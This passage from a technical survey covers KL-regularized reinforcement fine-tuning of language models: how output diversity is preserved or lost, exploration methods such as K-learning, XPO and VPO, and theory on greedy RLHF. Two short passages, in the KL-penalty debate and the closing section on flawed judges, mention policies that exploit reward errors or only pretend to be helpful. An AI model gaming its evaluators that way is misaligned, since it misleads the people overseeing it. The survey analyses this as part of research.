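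Dymetman reports that Kruszewski and colleagues found more diversity at lower values of α, with a trade-off between precision and coverage. He also cites *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), in which forward KL and a symmetric alternative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, improved both pass@1 and pass@k. This suggests that the usual methods had lost more diversity than their accuracy required.

Huang, Yan and colleagues propose another route. Their conditional KL penalty measures only how far the distribution among correct answers has moved:

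KL(π given correct ‖ π₀ given correct)

To estimate it, they take the log-ratio of the new model's probability to the reference model's for each correct answer in a group, then subtract the group's average. Log-ratios of 2, 2 and 5 become −1, −1 and 2, so only the third answer, whose probability has grown disproportionately, incurs a penalty. Wrong answers incur no penalty.

The filtered model has a success rate of 1 and a conditional divergence of 0, so it is the optimum at every β, and developers no longer have to weaken the penalty to get high accuracy. In the five-answer example at β = 1, the varied policy with 7% errors scores 0.93 and the policy that gives only one answer scores −0.61. The ordinary penalty at β = 0.01 ranks them in the opposite order.

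In tests on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a conditional penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved about as much variety among correct answers as an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 0.3, and gave consistently higher accuracy. Models trained without any penalty were more accurate on problems like the training set but collapsed on a much harder set. The experiments used a single random seed. Estimating the conditional penalty requires at least two correct answers to the same problem, and these experiments sampled only four answers per problem. If the model succeeds 10% of the time, only about 5% of these groups of four qualify, so the penalty rarely acts on hard problems.

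### Changing the rewards to spread probability

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, which they call inverse probability scaling. This removes the advantage that common outcomes have. For nonnegative rewards, their equations have a stationary point where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. If rewards are 0 or 1, all correct outcomes are equally probable at that point. With graded rewards, mediocre outcomes can together get too much probability. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and 100 others have rewards of 0.1, the best one gets a probability of only about 9%.

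The method was tested on HypoSpace, a benchmark where many hypotheses fit the same observations and the full list of valid ones is known. The table shows the share of valid hypotheses that each trained model found. The FlowRL method also has a broad target but approximates it with reverse KL.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | Inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
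| 3D structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

FlowRL's poor results suggest that a broad target isn't enough if training doesn't reach it. The 43.9% score for causal graphs came from the best of 15 combinations of settings, but the other 14 also beat GRPO, with scores from 17.6% to 42.2%.

The molecule results are less convincing. On one task, Sinha and colleagues report 1,478 high-scoring molecules for their method and 1 for the baseline, REINVENT. On a task with the same name and threshold, GX-Chen and colleagues report that REINVENT found 5,433. It found the first 100 in about 1,400 evaluations, fewer than the 5,000 that Sinha and colleagues allowed. The two setups may differ in other ways, but REINVENT's near-total failure in Sinha and colleagues' comparison makes that comparison hard to trust.

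The method estimates an outcome's probability by counting how often that outcome occurs in a group of answers. This works for final answers or graphs that a program can match. If every answer in a group is a different piece of text, all the counts are 1, every reward grows by the same factor, and GRPO's normalization cancels the change. To use the method on such text, a developer would have to decide which texts count as the same answer.

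Li and colleagues' method, distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), compares the model's relative probabilities for a group of answers with a target distribution, instead of counting. The target is proportional to exp(reward/α), where α is a temperature. DMPO adds the average squared difference between the two distributions to the GRPO loss. On optimization problems such as finding short routes, it raised a measure of solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% for problems in text and from 38.4% to 43.1% for problems in images. It improved results in mathematical reasoning and on unrelated tasks by about 2%.

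Li and colleagues describe this as an approximation of forward KL, but it has only some of forward KL's properties. The answers in each group come from the current model, so DMPO can't restore a solution that the model has stopped producing. DMPO also measures the model's preferences by the average log-probability per token. Two 100-token answers with averages of −0.5 and −0.6 count as nearly equal, at 52% and 48%, although the model is about 22,000 times as likely to write the first. A model can therefore match well on this measure and still have collapsed severely. The main scores measure quality, so they show that DMPO helps on these problems but don't show that it helps by preserving variety.

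### Is a spread of answers worth having?

Some researchers doubt that this kind of narrowing is a fault. Collapse to gibberish is clearly bad, but collapse to the best answer may be what training should achieve. On this view, a good decision-maker picks whatever looks best given what it knows, rather than choosing at random. If users want ten different answers, the reward should favor variety, and keeping the model close to internet text is a crude way to get it.

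Suppose one approach works on 60% of problems, another works on the remaining 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds of problem in advance. With one attempt, it should always use the first approach. With two independent attempts, always using the first approach still solves only 60% of problems, while choosing it with probability 0.6 each time solves 76%. But if the second attempt can depend on the result of the first, the model can switch approaches after a failure and solve every problem. Randomness helps here only because the attempts can't be coordinated. A reward for solving the problem given that earlier attempts failed would produce variety without randomness.

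The main reply is that rewards are unreliable. If people can't judge complex answers well enough to reward the truth, a policy that gives whatever scores highest will exploit their mistakes. A model that stays close to its reference model, conditioned on some desirable property, is limited to the kinds of text that people actually produce. This is a reason to keep the KL penalty, but it makes variety only a side effect of caution. The protection is also limited, because a small divergence still leaves room for rare, highly rewarded errors, and a reward for helpfulness may select text by a helpful assistant or by one that only pretends to be helpful.

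Korbak and colleagues' position makes the most sense for a model meant to represent a distribution. If a language model is a model of text or of human knowledge, its probabilities are part of what makes it accurate or inaccurate. For example, a model that gives only the most likely diagnosis has lost information, even if that diagnosis is the best single guess. The original distribution is useful only as a means to better decisions if the language model is instead a decision-maker that acts through text.

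The disagreement affects which remedy to choose. The filtered model and the conditional penalty keep the reference model's proportions, which is worthwhile if those proportions carry information. MARA and inverse probability scaling discard them, which makes sense for a chemist who wants many different candidate molecules and doesn't care which ones the reference model rated most probable.

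## Exploration and uncertainty about which answer is best

Variety has another use while a developer is still collecting feedback, because trying an answer of uncertain quality shows how good it is. Control as inference doesn't account for this benefit. It makes choices random but doesn't direct them toward the actions whose rewards are least known. Fine-tuning has the same limitation when new comparisons arrive during training. This limitation matters most when β is small and the reference model rarely gives the best answers.

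### What the posterior leaves out

The posterior in control as inference is a probability distribution over what an agent did, given that things went well and that the rewards are known. A learner that doesn't know the rewards needs the probability that each action is the best one, given the data so far. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) argues that the two are generally not closely related. The standard algorithms replace each unknown reward with its estimated average, so two actions with the same estimated average get the same probability, even if the learner has tried one of them a thousand times and the other never.

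Their smallest example has N actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 always pays the same amount, which is equally likely to be +2 or −2, and a single try reveals which. Every other action pays 0.999. Actions 1 and 2 therefore each have a 50% chance of being the best, and the others have none.

Soft Q-learning, the standard inference-based learner, picks each action with probability proportional to exp(average reward/β). Action 2 has an average reward of 0. With ten actions and β = 1, the learner picks action 2 only 4% of the time and picks one of the eight actions that can't be the best 85% of the time. At β = 0.1, it picks action 2 about once in 196,000 rounds.

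The table gives each learner's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with always taking the best action.

| Learner | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 2 |
| K-learning | At most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | Grows with the number of actions |

The Bayes-optimal learner accounts for what it will learn, so it tries action 2 at once. It loses nothing if the action's reward is +2 and loses 3 if the reward is −2, for an average loss of 1.5. Trying the action is worthwhile whenever more than three rounds remain.

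In each round of Thompson sampling, the learner draws one possibility at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. If action 2 has a reward of +2, the learner wastes an average of one round on action 1 before trying action 2. If action 2 has a reward of −2, the learner eventually tries it and incurs a regret of 3. The average regret across the two cases is 2.

Even at the best temperature, soft Q-learning's regret grows in proportion to N. That temperature is so high that the learner picks actions at random.

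O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that inference-based algorithms can do extremely well when exploration isn't the bottleneck. Their objection also doesn't apply to planning with known rewards.

### K-learning

K-learning repairs the method by giving each action the weight E[exp(Q/β)], where Q is the action's unknown value under optimal play and the average is over the learner's beliefs about Q. In the example, this replaces the ordinary average reward with the exponential average. The value of action 2 rises from 0 to 1.33 at β = 1 and to 1.93 at β = 0.1, both above action 1's reward of 1. With ten actions, the learner now picks action 2 13% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1.

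In larger problems, K-learning adds a bonus to the estimated reward of each action:

bonus = σ² / (2β · n)

Here n is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state, and σ is a constant that reflects how uncertain the rewards and transitions are. This is the optimistic reward of Hahami and colleagues, for a belief whose variance is σ²/n. The exponential average that made control as inference risk-seeking is useful here, because the learner tries the actions it overrates and the results correct its estimates. After 100 tries, the bonus is a hundredth of what it was after one. A bonus for randomness in the outcomes themselves would never shrink, because a gamble with known odds stays just as risky however many times it is played.

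K-learning also changes β over time according to a schedule. With a constant β, the learner would keep choosing inferior actions at a steady rate, so its regret would never stop growing. With both the bonus and the schedule, its regret bound matches the best known bound for Thompson sampling, up to logarithmic factors.

Another theorem bounds KL(P‖π), where P gives the true probability that each action is best and π is the K-learning policy. This is a forward KL, so it would be infinite if the policy gave zero probability to an action that might be best.

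O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested a grid in which the agent reaches the only reward by moving right at every step, with a small penalty for each move right. K-learning and Thompson sampling worked on large grids, while soft Q-learning did not. The results were similar with small neural networks, where K-learning and Thompson sampling used an ensemble of 20 networks to estimate uncertainty. They left open whether K-learning works in large, complex problems.

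### Inference over several steps

Knowing the probability that each action is best is still not enough when a plan has several steps. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of states. In each state, the learner can leave with zero reward or continue with a tiny negative reward. The last state gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability. Only leaving at once or continuing to the end can be optimal.

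At every state, continuing has a 50% chance of being the best action. A learner that continues with that probability, deciding independently at each state, leaves immediately half the time. Otherwise it nearly always leaves partway, which is never optimal. With 20 states, it needs about half a million episodes to reach the end, and soft Q-learning does no better.

Conditioning on the earlier steps having been optimal too fixes this. If continuing was right the first time, the reward in the last state must be +1, so the learner should keep going. It then reaches the end in two episodes on average, as Thompson sampling does.

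Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that this joint posterior leads to efficient exploration, but computing it is usually intractable. Their approximation, VAPOR, gives each action in each state its own temperature τ. It adds a bonus of σ²/(2τ) for uncertainty about the reward, where σ² acts as a variance, and a τ-weighted bonus for randomness. VAPOR reaches the end of the chain in the first episode.

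*EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) adds a second invented variable to the inference objective, which is "yes" when the agent is uncertain. The agent's reward then becomes a weighted average of the estimated reward and the uncertainty, with more weight on the estimate as data accumulate. Ma and Lee prove that the method's regret is close to the best possible in problems with finitely many states and actions.

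### When fine-tuning has something to explore

A developer with a fixed reward model can score any answer, so there is nothing to learn about the reward. Training may still fail to find the high-scoring answers, but that is a search problem. If the developer instead has a fixed set of comparisons, the true reward is uncertain, but the model's answers can't reduce that uncertainty.

Exploration matters when labelers compare answers that the model writes during training and the next version learns from those comparisons, as in online DPO. Online DPO relies on the model's random sampling to produce anything new, and researchers call this passive exploration.

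Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that passive exploration can fail badly when β is small. In their example, there are only two answers and the reference model rarely gives the better one. For any β below about 0.087, some reference model has a fixed chance of keeping online DPO well short of the optimum for

½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds

with one comparison per round. This is only 6 rounds at β = 0.05, but 134,000 at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

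Suppose β = 0.01 and the better of two answers has a reward 1 higher than the other, but the reference model gives it only once in 270,000 attempts. The KL penalty for always giving the better answer is about 0.125, much less than the reward gained, so the exact optimum gives it almost every time. But without other information about the rewards, training can't favor this answer until the model has written it at least once.

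### Exploratory preference optimization

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) adds one term to the DPO loss:

α · Σ log π(ỹ)

The sum is over answers ỹ that the reference model generated, and α sets the strength of the term. Minimizing the term makes those answers less probable, which leaves more probability for other answers. Each comparison pairs an answer from the current model with one from the reference model.

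The term amounts to optimism about the model's implicit reward. Lowering the average of log π(ỹ) raises KL(π₀‖π), and β times that divergence equals the exponential average of the implicit reward minus its ordinary average. In the three-answer example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, these averages are 0.77 and 0.50 at β = 1, and the divergence is 0.27. XPO therefore pushes the implicit reward of some answers well above that of the reference model's usual answers, as far as the comparisons allow.

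After T rounds, the best model found falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to √(C/T), ignoring logarithmic factors. C measures how well the best single distribution of answers could cover every model under consideration. In the two-answer example, C is at most 2, however rarely the reference model gives the better answer. The proof assumes that labelers follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the network can represent the optimum, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Xie and colleagues expect this minimum to become harder to find as β shrinks, so in practice XPO may lose some of its advantage at small β, where that advantage should matter most.

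They tested XPO by training Llama-3-8B in three rounds, with another model judging the comparisons. The table shows scores after the last round.

| Benchmark | Before | DPO in rounds | XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| GSM8K (math) | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

They warn that chat scores can differ by 3 to 4 points between runs with different random seeds. The chat gains of about 2 points could therefore be noise.

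### One objective for new and fixed comparisons

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, use one objective for both kinds of data. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward function that minimizes

misfit to the comparisons − s · α · J⋆

where J⋆ is the highest KL-regularized objective that any model could achieve with that reward. The sign s is +1 when new comparisons keep arriving and −1 when the data are fixed. If several reward functions fit about equally well, the first setting favors one that promises a lot and the second favors one that promises little.

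Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect comparisons between answers, so the optimistic version could raise J⋆ without limit by adding ever larger constants. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the rewards to average zero over a chosen set of answers. The extra term then becomes a log-probability term like XPO's. It makes the chosen answers less probable when new comparisons are arriving and more probable when the data are fixed. If the chosen answers are the preferred ones in the dataset, the pessimistic version is DPO plus supervised training on those answers, much like the patch Lambert describes.

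*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) objects that a bonus based on J⋆ has no effect on the final policy under a KL penalty. The proof lets the rewards shift by a constant, which the zero-average requirement rules out. If the chosen answers come from the reference model, the resulting term also meets the paper's own condition for optimism. The objection therefore seems to apply to the bonus as first written, not to the version that VPO trains with. The paper proposes a more general bonus that also works with other divergences, and reports that its best variant did better than several earlier exploratory methods.

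The experiments with VPO support pessimism more clearly than optimism. On a fixed set of comparisons built from science questions, DPO's accuracy dropped after about 1,000 training steps, while the pessimistic version kept its accuracy. The optimistic version beat online DPO in head-to-head comparisons of summaries, especially at the higher of two α settings, but its win rate against the starting model fluctuated more during training. In a chat test with a 7-billion-parameter model, VPO and DPO both had a win rate of 22.2% after three rounds. The guarantee for optimistic VPO also contains a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β, so it doesn't solve the small-β problem that XPO addresses.

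### Why greedy training can be enough

Greedy training fits a reward function to the comparisons collected so far, optimizes the usual KL-regularized objective and repeats, with no bonus for uncertainty. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the regret of greedy training, measured by the KL-regularized objective, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such guarantee without deliberate exploration.

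Because of the KL penalty, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, any optimal model gives each answer at least exp(−1/β) times its probability under the reference model. The model therefore keeps sampling every answer that the reference model gives, including those to which it currently assigns too little probability.

At small β, this protection becomes very weak. The bound on regret contains the factor exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.05. With so large a factor, even a logarithmic bound allows a very long delay, so it is consistent with the failure that Xie and colleagues prove. At β = 0.05, their theorem shows only that passive exploration can fail for 6 rounds. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether greedy training is good enough at common values of β. In simulations with six answers and β = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy training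 had slightly higher regret than optimistic methods.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, argues that even logarithmic regret understates how well greedy training performs. KL-regularized regret measures how closely the model matches an entire distribution over answers, but many applications need only the best answer. Kang therefore measures the reward lost by giving the answer that the fitted reward function ranks highest. By this measure, greedy training's total loss stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds it runs. When training uses a fixed set of comparisons between the reference model's answers, the expected loss shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons.

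These results need strong assumptions:

- The true reward function is among those that the developer considers, and the fit to the comparisons is exact.
- The set of reward functions is compact, which roughly means that a finite number of them can approximate all the rest.
- Under every reward function in the set, the best answer to each prompt beats all others by at least some fixed margin.

The last assumption is hard to accept for long texts, where changing one word of the best answer often gives another just as good. Kang defends it as a restriction to differences large enough for people to notice. A looser version that required only some answer from the best group might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

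For pairwise comparisons, the upper bound on total loss also contains the factor exp(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute value of any reward. With B = 1, this factor is about 3,000 at β = 1 and 5.5 × 10³⁴ at β = 0.1. The result for fixed comparisons avoids this factor, but its rate depends on how well the comparisons reveal that a reward function is wrong, and a rare answer seldom appears in them.

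Kang's simulations used six answers that were equally likely under the reference model, with β between 0.33 and 1. Well before round 100, the fitted reward function was picking the best answer almost every time. This shows how quickly greedy training can work when good answers are common, but it doesn't test the case that worries Xie and colleagues.

### When to be optimistic and when to be pessimistic

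K-learning's bonus for uncertain rewards doesn't conflict with the advice to penalize them, because the two apply to different tasks. The bonus is a form of optimism, which is useful when choosing which answers to send to labelers, since their labels will correct a mistaken guess. When a model is trained on fixed feedback, no new label will reveal an overrated answer, and the model may give that answer to every user, so pessimism is more appropriate.

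In the one-unknown-action problem, suppose a developer can have one answer labeled before releasing a model, and the label reveals that answer's reward. A developer who is optimistic when choosing what to label picks the unknown answer. The released model then gives that answer if its reward turned out to be +2 and the safe answer otherwise, for an average reward of 1.5. A developer who is pessimistic at the labeling stage never tests the unknown answer, so the model gives the safe answer, for a reward of 1. A developer who skips labeling and is optimistic at release gives users the untested answer, which has an average reward of 0.

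A system that both collects feedback and serves users therefore needs two policies, or at least two settings of the same one. It can use an optimistic policy to generate answers for labeling, then train the released model on all the comparisons with a neutral or pessimistic objective. Envelope sampling similarly uses a special distribution only to choose which answers experts label. As published, neither XPO nor the online version of VPO ends with a pessimistic training pass, so their experiments don't test optimistic collection followed by pessimistic training.

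If the system learns directly from its users, each answer has to both help the user and provide information, and the developer must weigh the harm of giving a user a bad answer against the value of what the system learns from it. An uncertain restaurant recommendation may be worth trying if thousands of later users will benefit, but an uncertain drug dose should not be tested on a user, whatever the model would learn.

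Optimism also depends on accurate feedback. If the labels come from a flawed judge, an optimistic policy will try unusual answers and may find some that the judge rates too highly, and the labels will then reinforce the mistake. The language model experiments with XPO and VPO collected their new comparisons from AI judges, so they show how well optimism finds answers that such judges rate highly, which may differ from what people would prefer.
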